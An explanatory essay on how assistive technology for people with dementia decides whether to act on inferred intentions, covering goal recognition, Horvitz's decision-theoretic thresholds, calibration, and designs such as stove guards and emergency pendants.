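# When assistive systems should act on inferred intentions and when they should defer to the user

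## What an assistive system has to decide

Assistive systems help people do things that an impairment has made difficult. Many of them wait for the user to press a button or speak a command. Others monitor what the user is doing, estimate what they are trying to do, and offer help without being asked. Designers of this second kind have to decide when an estimate is good enough to act on and when to leave the decision to the user. Most of the practical experience comes from technology for people with dementia, a decline in memory, reasoning and communication that gradually makes daily life harder.

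A woman with dementia stands still at a bathroom sink with the water running. A camera above her is connected to a computer that can play spoken prompts. *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) describes a system of this kind. Its software locates the hands and the towel in the camera images and uses their positions to estimate how far the person has got with washing. These positions don't show why she is standing still. Her hands could be in the same place whether she has forgotten why she came, knows why but can't start the next movement, is waiting for the water to run warm, has finished and not turned it off, or came to rinse a cup that is still in the kitchen.

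Inactivity is poor evidence of why a person has stopped, even for a human observer in the same room. Wherton (2008), in *Exploring the requirements for technology to support people with dementia*, filmed six people with mild to moderate dementia making tea, soup or beans on toast in their own kitchens. Wherton counted inactivity as a problem if it lasted at least five seconds and didn't suit the step, as waiting for a kettle would. Thirteen episodes met this definition, twelve of them from the same two people. Sometimes naming the next part of the task was enough to get the person started, but at other times Wherton also had to point at the right object. The first pattern suggests a memory lapse and the second a failure to notice the relevant objects, but Wherton's method could not reliably distinguish the two.

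### Inferred intentions and what they are not

An inferred intention is a goal that a system attributes to a person from observed behaviour, without having been told it. Computer scientists divide this inference into several tasks. *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (2022) distinguishes activity recognition, which turns raw sensor data into a label such as "rinsing hands", from goal recognition, which identifies what the person is trying to achieve. Plan recognition recovers the full sequence of actions, including those still to come. The 2022 paper treats "intention" and "goal" as the same thing, whereas *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) reserves "intention" for a commitment to carrying out a plan. Under the narrower definition, if the woman at the sink has forgotten what she came for, she may have had an intention a minute ago and have none now. A prompt would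 then revive an old intention or supply a new one instead of serving a current one.

It also matters whether she knows about the camera. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) calls recognition "keyhole" when the observed person is unaware of the process and "intended" when the person is aware of it. People who know that a system is trying to follow what they are doing can make their movements easier to read, but she won't do this if she has forgotten the camera.

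It is easy to confuse a person's intention with the next step of a task. The next step depends only on the task. Once the water is on, the next step in handwashing is to use soap, but a prompt to do so is useless to the woman if she came to fill a vase. A person can also intend to do a task but make a movement that isn't one of its steps. One man in Wherton's study wanted tea, but he tore open a teabag and emptied the leaves into his cup. An observer who saw only that movement could easily have guessed some other goal.

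A person's needs can also differ from their intentions. A need is whatever the person's health or safety requires, regardless of what they are trying to do at that moment. Another of Wherton's participants heated beans on a gas cooker, left the burner lit and rested his plate on it to serve them. He intended to serve the beans, but he needed the gas off. He agreed at once when Wherton pointed this out.

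A long-standing wish is a preference that someone has held for years, whether or not it is guiding them now. A woman who has always washed her hands before meals may be at the sink today only to rinse a cup. A system that has learned her habits would wrongly infer that she intends to wash her hands. A person can also have interests that they do not recognise. Suppose the woman has handled raw chicken but is certain that her hands are clean. Washing them would be good for her, but she does not intend to do it, and unlike the man with the gas burner, she would reject the suggestion.

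Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists similar options for AI systems in general. An AI agent could follow a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, or the person's interests. A system that only watches has direct evidence of only the revealed preferences. Even this evidence is weak, because many different goals could make any observed behaviour the best choice. Standing still, for example, is probably compatible with more goals than almost any other behaviour. Gabriel, drawing on earlier work on machine learning, calls this problem "degeneracy".

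Human judges have the same difficulty. Wherton had a second rater code part of the video, and the two agreed well overall (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). All their disagreements were about whether an error had happened at all, and they clustered in types of error where someone fails to do something. In one clip, a woman poured soup into a bowl without heating it. One rater thought she had forgotten to heat it, and the other thought she was about to put the bowl in the microwave. Nobody saw what she would have done next because Wherton had stepped in to help, which shows that helping early can make it impossible to tell whether the help was needed.

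Much of the research on prompting avoids a large part of this problem by fixing the goal in advance. In the handwashing trial, a caregiver brought each participant to the sink and asked them to wash their hands. In Wherton's kitchens, researcher and participant agreed beforehand on what to make. That left only the person's place in the task, and whether they were stuck, to be inferred. A system in an ordinary home also has to work out the goal, so success rates from studies of this type probably overstate how well it would do.

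### The devices and their users

*Assistive technology for cognitive rehabilitation* (LoPresti, Mihailidis and Kirsch, 2004) reviews about twenty years of devices that compensate for impaired memory, attention or planning in people with brain injury, stroke and multiple sclerosis as well as dementia. These devices are now usually called cognitive assistive technology, though older texts use the terms cognitive orthoses or prostheses. They range from medication alarms to robotic caregivers. Many support activities of daily living, the basic self-care tasks such as washing, dressing and eating.

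Simple reminder devices infer nothing. A pill alarm rings at eight o'clock whether or not the person has taken the pill. A system needs to make inferences when its help depends on what the person has been doing. Mihailidis and colleagues describe two earlier systems that do this. Autominder uses sensors to check whether someone has done a scheduled activity and reminds them only if they have not. Archipel tries to recognise what a person is cooking and fits its cues to that plan.

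A current example is CrossSense, a pair of smart glasses with a voice assistant called Wispy. It won the £1 million Longitude Prize on Dementia in March 2026, out of 24 semi-finalists (De Poli, Knapp and colleagues, 2026, *Innovation by Design*). The University of Sussex says the target for public release is early 2027. Elton (2026), in *Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia*, watched a 71-year-old woman make tea with the glasses on. Wispy told her to pour the water carefully and asked whether she wanted milk and sugar, and she asked it where the milk was. She lives alone, is still very independent and had used the glasses in about half a dozen sessions. She likes them, but a magazine feature about one user in the early stages cannot show how well the guidance works.

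Severity matters a good deal in interpreting such reports, and studies commonly describe it with the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a test of cognitive impairment scored out of 30. Mihailidis and colleagues give the usual bands: 26 to 30 means no impairment, 20 to 25 mild, 10 to 19 moderate and 0 to 9 severe. The bands are rough. During the eight-week handwashing trial, one man's score rose from 19 to 20, which moved him from moderate to mild, while one woman's rose from 12 to 18 and she stayed in the moderate band. The scores also didn't closely track how well people washed their hands or responded to prompts. In Wherton's study, however, the two participants with the lowest scores accounted for nearly all of the inactivity and aimless handling of objects. Each study had six participants, so neither result is strong evidence, but a designer would be unwise to set the level of help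 from an MMSE score alone.

### An older argument about software

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated at two conferences when software should take the initiative. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the result immediately and can reverse it. He argued that users of such interfaces can predict what will happen and can therefore take responsibility for it. The press release for CHI 97 (1997), one of the two conferences, added that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and interests and act on them unprompted. She thought computers had become too complex and users too busy to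 do without agents, and noted that people already hand their cars to mechanics without caring how the repair gets done. But she called the two approaches complementary and wanted users to be able to bypass the agent, and Shneiderman accepted adaptive software as long as the interface users saw remained predictable. When an audience member raised cockpits and medical systems, Maes replied that she had concentrated on problems where errors do little harm, such as choosing a bad web page.

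Neither position fits the example of the woman at the sink very well. Direct manipulation assumes a user who can form a command and carry it out, which she may be unable to do. Errors in a kitchen with a gas cooker can also be serious.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz tried to combine the two traditions. LookOut, a program Horvitz developed at Microsoft Research, read the user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar without asking. If LookOut did nothing when the user wanted help, the user could start it by clicking an icon. The user could also dismiss an unwanted offer by saying "no" or closing the message. Much of the design depends on the user's ability to correct the system, which people with moderate or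 severe dementia may lack.

### The range of responses

At the sink, the system has more than three options. The least intrusive is to keep watching. It could give a hint, such as a light above the soap dispenser, which draws the woman's attention but leaves her to work out what it means. It could tell her to use the soap. It could ask what she wants, but then she has to understand the question, find an answer and give it. It could also turn off the tap itself, or call a person, which brings somebody else into her bathroom.

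This order is a convention, and designers have reasons to depart from it. Horvitz puts asking between doing nothing and acting, because a busy office worker can answer a question in a second. Mihailidis and colleagues leave asking out. Their handwashing system can observe, give a less or a more detailed spoken prompt, add a video, or summon the caregiver. It does not depend on a reply, because they judged that nobody can reasonably expect button presses or other explicit feedback from people with Alzheimer's disease or from overworked caregivers. The woman whom Elton met answered questions happily, but she was in the early stages of dementia, and the handwashing system was for people with moderate to severe dementia.

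Intrusiveness also varies within each kind of response. Wherton helped participants by first reminding them of the overall goal ("make one cup of tea"), then of the next part of the task, then of the specific action, then naming the action while pointing, and finally doing it for them. Vaguer help has an advantage when the system is unsure what the user intends, because it can suit several possible goals. Horvitz similarly recommends that software do less, but do it correctly, when it is unsure. Actions can also be trivial or serious. The Gator Tech Smart House, an experimental home for older people, closes the blinds without being asked when the sun is out and the television is on, but the resident can open them again.

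### Four outcomes

The result depends on whether the person needed or wanted help and whether the system gave any. Signal detection theory, which deals with telling signals from noise, has names for the four combinations.

| | System intervenes | System holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Person needed or wanted help | Hit | Miss (missed intervention) |
| Person did not need or want help | False alarm (false intervention) | Correct rejection |

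If the woman is stuck, a prompt is a hit and silence is a miss. If she is waiting for warm water, the same prompt is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

The table doesn't cover what help the system gives or when it gives it. A system may be right that the user is stuck but name the wrong step. Mihailidis and colleagues dealt with this by scoring every prompt separately, so three wrong prompts followed by a right one counted as three false alarms and one hit. A prompt after two seconds may interrupt someone who was about to move, while the same prompt after twenty may be welcome, so Wherton had to choose how long to wait before counting anything as a problem.

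The phrase "needed or wanted" combines two standards that can conflict. Mihailidis and colleagues sorted outcomes by whether the participant had made an error in washing their hands. Horvitz sorted them by whether the user had the goal in question, and gave each of the four outcomes a value to calculate how probable the goal must be before acting is better than waiting. The two methods usually agree. They disagree about a woman who has handled raw chicken and believes that her hands are clean. Prompting her to use the soap is a hit if the standard is correct handwashing, but a false alarm if the standard is what she wants.

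## How sure a system should be before it acts

Horvitz published the method for calculating how probable a goal must be in 1999, and researchers who design assistants today still build on it.

### The threshold probability

Each of the four outcomes has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the user. If the system acts, the utility is u(act, goal) when the user has the goal in question and u(act, no goal) when they don't. If it holds back, the utilities are u(wait, goal) and u(wait, no goal). Let p be the probability that the user has the goal, given everything the system has observed. The expected utility (EU) of each option is the average of its two utilities, weighted by how likely each situation is:

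EU(act) = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

EU(wait) = p × u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) × u(wait, no goal)

The system should choose the option with the higher expected utility. Only two differences matter for this. Call the gain from acting when the goal is present B, so that B = u(act, goal) − u(wait, goal). Call the loss from acting when the goal is absent C, so that C = u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives pB − (1 − p)C. As long as B and C are both positive, this is zero at one value of p, the threshold probability:

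p* = C / (C + B)

The system should act if the probability that the user wants the action is above a threshold, p*, and otherwise wait. If the benefit of a wanted action (B) equals the harm of an unwanted one (C), the threshold is 0.5. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold rises to 0.9.

This rule appeared first in medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer described it in 1975 for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), which is the same formula with H, for harm, in place of C. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable because it can kill quickly, with lung cancer, where they want to be almost certain before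 starting chemotherapy.

An Apple Watch that detects a fall asks the wearer whether they are all right and calls the emergency services after 60 seconds. Mutlu's lecture slides, *AI as Design Material*, describe the benefit as life-saving, the harm from a mistake as embarrassment and the threshold as high, but with those stakes the formula gives a low threshold. If a needed call does 99 times as much good as a needless one does harm, the watch should call whenever the probability that a call is needed is above 1%. A designer who wants a higher threshold must believe that needless calls do more harm than embarrassment, for instance by tying up ambulances.

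### Asking as a third option

Asking the user adds two more utilities, u(ask, goal) and u(ask, no goal). Horvitz expects asking to be a little worse than acting when the user has the goal, because answering takes a moment, and better than acting when the user doesn't. The table gives invented values for someone who has just opened an email and may want to schedule a meeting. The last three columns show the expected utilities at three probabilities.

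| | Goal | No goal | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Act | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Waiting is best at 0.2, asking at 0.5 and acting at 0.9. Applying the formula for p* to two options at a time gives the exact switching points. Compared with waiting, asking gains 0.45 when the goal is present (0.85 − 0.4) and loses 0.2 when it is absent (0.9 − 0.7), so the threshold between them is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.45), or about 0.31. Compared with asking, acting gains 0.15 when the goal is present and loses 0.7 when it is absent, so the threshold is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 0.82. Without the option of asking, the system would switch from waiting to acting at 0.6.

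If the user has a large screen, an unwanted calendar window no longer covers the message, and u(act, no goal) rises from 0 to 0.5. The threshold between asking and acting falls from 0.82 to 0.57, while the threshold between waiting and asking stays at 0.31 because it doesn't depend on the utility of acting. If the user is instead in a hurry, a miss is worse, and u(wait, goal) falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The threshold between waiting and asking then falls to 0.21, and the threshold between asking and acting doesn't change.

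These figures assume that the user answers correctly. Doctors face a similar problem with diagnostic tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that when a test is available, the single treatment threshold becomes two, one for testing and one for treating without a test, and that both depend on the test's accuracy. The same is true of questions. If the system always follows the answer, but the answer is right only four times in five, asking is worth 0.73 when the goal is present and 0.52 when it is absent, and the range of probabilities in which asking is the best option shrinks from 0.31–0.82 to 0.54–0.66. If the answer is right only seven times in ten, asking is never the best option. This supports the decision by Mihailidis and colleagues to leave questions out of a system for people with moderate to severe dementia.

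### How LookOut applied the analysis

LookOut estimated p with a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. His patent on the method, *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action*, gives the example "How about lunch on Thursday?" The software identifies a likely appointment, infers that lunch means about noon and enters "Lunch with Bob" in the calendar. The sender and the other recipients can also affect the probability. A message about a meeting from the user's manager to a small group is stronger evidence than one to a large mailing list.

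LookOut had default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. The patent's example thresholds are 0.4 for suggesting an action and 0.7 for acting without approval. It describes a wary user who sets the second threshold at 0.9 and a more trusting one who sets it at 0.7. A threshold set directly still implies something about utilities. The wary user's 0.9 implies that, compared with asking first, acting does nine times as much harm when the action is unwanted as it does good when the action is welcome. Users could also run LookOut in a manual mode, in which it only marked its icon when it would have acted, so they could judge its guesses before relying on them.

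Offering help too early would interrupt someone still reading. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar service themselves. This time followed an S-shaped curve, rising with message length and then levelling off. LookOut delayed its offers accordingly and could also fit the delay to an individual user. If it couldn't identify a day and time, it only opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the user to finish.

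If the user didn't answer a question from LookOut, the question disappeared after a while. How long LookOut waited depended on how likely it was that the user wanted help, and it waited longer if it detected the user saying "hmm". LookOut therefore withdrew when the user didn't respond, whereas the Apple Watch calls for help if the user doesn't respond after a fall. Both designs make sense, because a busy reader has many reasons not to reply, while a person who has fallen may be unconscious. Silence is harder to interpret when the user has dementia.

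The threshold rule is one of Horvitz's twelve principles, which Mutlu groups under four questions: whether acting is worthwhile, whether the system has enough information, whether the moment is right and whether the user stays in control. Horvitz wants automation to offer real value over what users can do by hand, and to run only when its expected benefits justify it. The system should account for uncertainty about the user's goals, ask about the uncertainties that matter, and give less precise help when uncertainty is higher. To time its actions well, it should take account of the user's focus, limit the damage from bad guesses and behave politely. To keep the user in control, it should be easy to start, stop and correct, remember recent exchanges and keep learning.

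Horvitz demonstrated LookOut in a widely broadcast television commercial in 1998. According to Mutlu, Microsoft never released LookOut, but products such as Google Calendar, which adds events from email, still follow its pattern of acting, asking or waiting.

### Miscalibrated probabilities

The thresholds are only useful if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the user wants to schedule something in about 70% of the messages the system scores at 70%. LookOut's probabilities may not have been calibrated, because half the messages in its training set were about scheduling, and in most inboxes the share is probably much lower. If it is one in ten, a message that scores 82% after training on the balanced set, enough to act in the example above, should score only about 34%, which is barely enough to ask. Horvitz doesn't mention a correction for this, though LookOut kept learning from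 each user's own mail, which would have reduced the problem over time.

Designers sometimes change the mix of training examples to make a classifier more or less cautious. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves how large the change should be in theory, but argues that it has little effect with some standard learning methods. It is simpler to estimate the probabilities accurately and then move the threshold.

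A system's confidence estimates can often be made accurate. *When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) studied software that predicts a person's next action during activities of daily living, so that an assistive device can support it. The software's raw confidence often didn't match how frequently it was correct. Recalibrating the probabilities after training cut the mismatch by about a factor of ten without affecting accuracy, and a simple rule then determined whether the device acted or held back. But calibration can fail when conditions change, as the survey *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out. A system calibrated on volunteers in a laboratory kitchen may be badly wrong about one person at home, and as a person's dementia progresses, their past data will gradually stop matching how they behave.

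### Unknown utilities

Designers can misjudge which errors users mind more. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested this with a scheduling assistant, similar to LookOut, that highlighted meeting requests in emails. Both versions of the assistant classified 10 of 20 messages correctly, but one made eight false alarms and two misses, and the other made two false alarms and eight misses. The researchers expected users to prefer the version with fewer false alarms, as practitioners had told them. But the 325 participants in the analysis preferred the version with fewer misses. They rated its acceptability at 5.65 out of 7, against 5.12 for the other, and judged it more accurate by about 13 percentage points, although the two were equally accurate.

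Kocielnik and colleagues think the likely reason is that false alarms were easier to recover from than misses. A user can ignore an unwanted highlight, but after a miss they have to enter the meeting by hand. A spoken prompt in a bathroom is harder to ignore, so the preference may not hold there.

Asking users what they want is only a partial solution. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of people drafting emails, notes that stated preferences often differ from behaviour. Research on interruptions has found that natural breaks in a task are a better guide than urgency to when help is welcome, though many people assume it is most welcome under time pressure. Medicine hasn't settled how sure to be before acting either. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that the treatment threshold varies with the severity of the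 illness and with how individual doctors and patients weigh the risks, and that there is no consensus on how to determine it, despite repeated attempts.

The formula also requires probabilities and utilities to be independent, as Djulbegovic and colleagues stress. Suppose a designer takes p to be the probability that the woman at the sink will scald herself, and also lowers the utility of waiting in proportion to that probability. The calculation then counts the risk of scalding twice, and the system will prompt too readily.

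The main reply is that rough utilities are often good enough. The difference in expected utility between acting and waiting is (B + C) × (p − p*), which is small near the threshold. In the example without asking, a designer who set the threshold at 0.7 instead of 0.6 would make the wrong choice only when p lay between those values, and would lose at most 0.15 in expected utility. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) offers some experimental support. It measured an assistant's suggestions by F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both false alarms and misses. Choosing the best threshold after seeing the test results improved F1 by at most 1.5 points over a threshold of 0.5. Applying a threshold chosen on four language models to a fifth lowered F1 by 0.4 points on average.

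This evidence is weaker than it looks because F1 weighs the two kinds of error by a fixed formula, regardless of how much each matters to a particular user, and an AI judge decided when help was needed. Rough utilities are also less safe to use when the stakes are very uneven. If the benefit of a needed emergency call is 9.9 times the harm of a needless one instead of 99 times, the probability threshold for calling rises from 1% to about 9%.

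### Whose utilities they are

Even accurately measured utilities may reflect the wrong person's preferences. Care home staff have to respond to false alarms, so they may want fewer of them than a resident's family does, while the resident may care most about not hearing a voice in the bathroom. For medical treatment, Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the patient minds harm from treatment relative to harm from the disease. In their model, a patient who gives treatment harm twice the weight needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment. LookOut's adjustable utilities served the same purpose, but a person with moderate dementia may be unable to set them, in which case someone else has to choose for them.

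The user's wishes can also conflict with their needs, as in the example of the raw chicken. *PRISM* (2026) describes a method for software assistants that separately estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept it. The assistant speaks only if the probability of acceptance exceeds a threshold, which depends on the probability of need and on how harmful false alarms and misses would be. When the case is close to the threshold, the assistant does more computation before deciding. In tests, the method produced fewer false alarms than simpler alternatives and detected the same share of real needs. For the woman at the sink, the probability of need would be high and the probability of acceptance low, and the designer would still have to decide how much a high need should count against a likely refusal.

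A deeper objection is that expected utility puts everything on one scale, so a large enough estimated benefit can outweigh any refusal. Tang and colleagues answer this by treating permission as a fixed limit. Their system first rules out every action that the user hasn't authorised or that carries too high a risk of severe harm, then compares the utilities of the rest. The system can't infer permission from behaviour. Accepting ten draft replies doesn't authorise the software to send the eleventh, though the software may ask for permission.

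### Effects on later decisions

Horvitz's equations compare the options at a single moment. Tang and colleagues treat them as a special case of a longer decision process in which the system can look and choose again. If the system can watch the woman at the sink for five more seconds and then prompt her, holding back now does less harm than the one-step analysis implies. In the worked example, raising u(wait, goal) from 0.4 to 0.6 to reflect this moves the threshold for asking from 0.31 to 0.44.

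A system can also wait too long. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) criticises robots that help only once their estimate has settled on one goal. If there are many possible goals, the person may have almost finished the task by then.

A question is useful only if the answer could change what the system does next, however uncertain the system is. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that simulates likely answers, estimates how much each would improve its action, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's trouble. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for an assistant specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong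 answer, it often estimated that asking first would bring no benefit. A language model played the users in these tests and always replied, which many people with dementia would not do.

The source of a probability also matters if the system can learn, although it makes no difference to a single decision taken alone. In *Vision*, a paper about home assistants, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a 70% estimate based on a long record of one person's choices from a 70% estimate based mainly on other people. In the first case, the person's choices may vary, and further questions would only annoy them, so it may be best to take the likelier action if it is easy to undo. In the second case, one question could establish the person's preference for months. An and colleagues propose this as a direction for research and have not tested it with users.

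Helping can also change the person. Frequent prompts may weaken their ability to do a task unprompted, and this harm isn't visible in any single decision. Tang and colleagues include a term for long-term benefits that the user endorses, which in principle accounts for the harm. But the designer then needs a model of how the person will respond over weeks or months, and mistakes in that model will distort every decision that relies on it.

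Such a model is hard to learn from the system's own experience. According to Tang and colleagues, a system sees the user's reaction after it intervenes, but after staying silent it usually can't tell whether help was needed. If it learns only from accepted offers, it will favour moments when people readily say yes and overlook others who would have benefited. LookOut partly avoided this problem because users could open the calendar themselves, and it recorded the messages where they did so as ones where help would have been welcome. The woman at the sink has no similar way to signal that she wants help, so if she walks away with soap on her hands, the system has to infer whether it should have spoken.

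## Asking the user before acting

A system that is unsure whether to act can give the user a say in four ways. Suppose a woman has left a pan on a hot hob and gone into the next room. The system could ask her an open question, propose an action and wait for a yes, announce an action and go ahead unless she objects, or act immediately and make the action easy to undo. The choice matters most when she doesn't respond, because the system then acts only under the last two options.

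| Design | At the hob | If she doesn't respond | Who bears the cost if that is the wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What are you cooking?" | The system learns nothing and needs a fallback | Depends on the fallback |
| Proposal | "Shall I turn the hob off?" | The hob stays on | The woman and her neighbours, if there is a fire |
| Announcement with a veto | "The hob will go off in one minute unless you press the button" | The hob goes off | The woman, whose meal is half cooked |
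| Action with an undo | The hob goes off, and a button turns it on again | The hob stays off | The woman, if she doesn't notice or can't work the button |

### What happens when nobody answers

When the wearer of an emergency pendant presses its button, a speakerphone in the home connects to a call centre. *Development of an automated speech recognition interface for personal emergency response systems* (Hamill, Young and colleagues, 2009) describes the protocol of Lifeline, a Canadian service. Its operators introduce themselves, ask "How may I help you?" and then decide with the wearer whom to send, if anyone. An open question makes sense because the operator can tell little from the press alone, since the wearer may have fallen or may have leaned on the button.

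If the wearer says nothing, the operator assumes that something is wrong. Medical Alert's *Emergency Response Experience* explains that the operator calls the wearer's phone and sends emergency help if nobody picks up. Responders may therefore be sent to a wearer who is well. Hamill and colleagues add that responders sometimes have to break a door or window to get in, and that relatives can lose hours of work. They cite one call-centre manager's estimate that up to 85% of calls may be false alarms. Some of these alarms start because a subscriber hasn't responded to a routine check-in.

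A basic pendant alarm does nothing until the wearer presses its button, as if silence meant that all was well. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90 in Cambridge for a year. Call alarms were widely available, but in most falls that left someone on the floor for a long time, the person didn't use one. People with severe cognitive impairment had about eight times the odds of lying there for an hour or more, although the sample was small and the true figure could be anywhere from two to 31. *The Personal Emergency Response System as a Technology Innovation*, a review of research on these alarms, reports that some people can't press the button, some forget to wear the alarm and some forget that they are wearing it. Age UK offers a pendant that automatically calls the response team when it detects a hard fall, and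 the team arranges help even if the wearer can't speak.

Hunches, a feature of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, originally asked users before acting. According to TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands*, if a user said "Goodnight" while a light was still on, Alexa offered to turn it off. The user had to agree aloud or tap a notification on their phone. If they did neither, the light stayed on and they paid for a little electricity. Asking first is reasonable when the loss from not acting is that small.

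When a user doesn't answer a proposal, a system can bring in a person instead of treating the silence as a no. Hamill and colleagues built a prototype that replaced the pendant operator's open question with a series of recorded yes/no questions, such as whether the user needed an ambulance. The prototype confirmed each choice before acting on it. If it detected no answer, it connected the user to a live operator.

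Stove guards warn the user before acting and let the user veto the action. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *Cooking fire safety devices* suggests them for homes where dementia makes using the hob dangerous. A sensor near the hob monitors heat, smoke and whether anyone is there. If it detects danger, it sounds an alarm, then cuts the power unless someone presses the reset button. Innohome's guard gives the user one minute to respond, according to its *Meaning of alarm signals*. A Safera guard gives only 15 seconds, according to Dumont's *Hob Guard User Manual*. A longer countdown helps someone who moves slowly, but it also lets the pan get hotter.

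How strongly a user's silence suggests danger depends on the user. Suppose a guard sounds 100 alarms, ten for real danger and 90 for ordinary cooking, and cuts the power whenever the cook doesn't press a button. A cook without dementia usually presses it during ordinary cooking, but has often left the kitchen when there is real danger. She fails to respond to 18 of the 90 ordinary alarms and eight of the ten serious ones, so eight of the 26 power cuts (31%) prevent a fire. A cook with dementia who rarely understands the alarm might fail to respond to 80% of both kinds, so only eight of the 80 power cuts (10%) prevent a fire. Since 10% of all the alarms are for real danger, danger is about three times as likely when the first cook doesn't respond, but no more likely when the second doesn't. Cutting the power may still be right in both cases because a fire is so much worse than a spoiled meal,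 but the cook with dementia has 72 ordinary meals interrupted instead of 18.

Alexa's Hunches feature can also act first and leave the user to undo the result. Amazon's *Coming Soon* (2020) announced that customers would be able to let Alexa turn off lights, start a robotic vacuum cleaner or switch a water heater to an energy-saving mode without asking each time. The user can turn a light back on or change the water heater's setting back in a second, but the water still takes time to heat. A user who does nothing may be content with the change or may not have noticed it.

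The user must also be able to carry out the undo. After either stove guard cuts the power, the user must turn every knob to zero and then press a button to restore it. Dumont's manual warns that the cooker's hot-hob lights stop working after a shut-off, although the hob may still be hot. *Fire risk and safety for people living with dementia at home* (James and Clark, 2025) reviews research in which some shut-off devices blew fuses, and some people ate their meals cold because they couldn't get the electricity back on.

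Some systems alert a relative when the user doesn't respond. *Gerontechnology*, a study of family carers, describes a cooking guard that allows a set period of cooking, such as 45 minutes, and then alerts the user on a screen and by voice. If the cooking continues, it sends an alarm to the carer. This protects the user without spoiling a meal, but the carer has to be available whenever the user doesn't respond. James and Clark found that most family carers valued such alerts, while others preferred to remain relatives rather than become carers responsible for everyday safety.

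### Whether asking always respects the user

The argument for always asking first is that a system's guess about what someone wants may be wrong, and the person knows better. Asking leaves the decision with them, so it respects them even if the guess was bad. Asking works well for someone deciding whether to leave a light on. But it assumes that the user notices the question, understands it, remembers what it is about, can answer it and means the answer.

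Users don't always notice a system's question. Hamill and colleagues note that many older people have hearing loss and turn up the television or radio, which can drown out speech. Apple allows for this in its watch, which taps the wearer's wrist before calling the emergency services after a fall and sounds an alert that gets louder, so that someone nearby can hear it too.

Even people who hear an alarm may not understand it. James and Clark note that people with dementia may no longer recognise the sound of an alarm or know what to do about it. Users of Innohome's guard have to tell several signals apart. A short beep every few seconds from the control unit behind the cooker means the timer will turn the cooker off within a minute, and the user should press the sensor once. A short signal from the same unit about every five seconds means the cooker is already off, and the user should turn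 the knobs to zero before pressing the sensor. The sensor above the cooker has two other signals, at a higher pitch. In the research James and Clark reviewed, even some relatives and professionals didn't know whether a shut-off device responded to time or to temperature, and some homecare professionals thought it "almost impossible" for their clients with dementia to learn how it worked.

Asking users whether they understand a device is not a reliable way to find out. In *Smart Assistive Technology for Cooking for People With Cognitive Impairments*, Gagnon-Roy, Pinard and colleagues (2022) tested a cooking assistant with ten adults who had moderate to severe brain injuries. The assistant gives step-by-step guidance, warns of dangers such as a forgotten burner and turns the stove off if the user doesn't respond. Participants gave its safety system 78.5 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire,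 and most thought they could use the assistant with little or no support. But all ten needed help from the occupational therapist at least once, and four needed it continuously. The participants were new to the assistant and were exploring all its functions, so they might have needed less help after more practice.

A user may also understand a question but have forgotten what prompted it. In earlier studies of COACH, the handwashing system, some participants washed the towel or their face after a caregiver had asked them to wash their hands. Mihailidis and colleagues therefore included the reminder "you're washing your hands" in half of the prompts for the later version. A question about the hob would need a similar reminder, because someone who has forgotten the pan won't know what "Shall I turn it off?" refers to.

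Answering can be difficult too. Hamill and colleagues tested their prototype with four healthy adults aged 20 to 30, who each acted out three situations. The software misheard or missed 11 of the 52 words they spoke. All 12 conversations still ended with the right decision because the system confirmed each choice. But two errors in a row could cause a wrong decision, and the researchers calculated that this would happen about 4.5% of the time, which they considered far too often for emergencies. Older users would probably have more trouble. Young, Rochon and Mihailidis (2016) report in *Exploratory analysis of real personal emergency response call conversations* that speech recognition makes more errors with older voices, and that pain, strong emotion and conditions such as stroke can make speech even harder to recognise.

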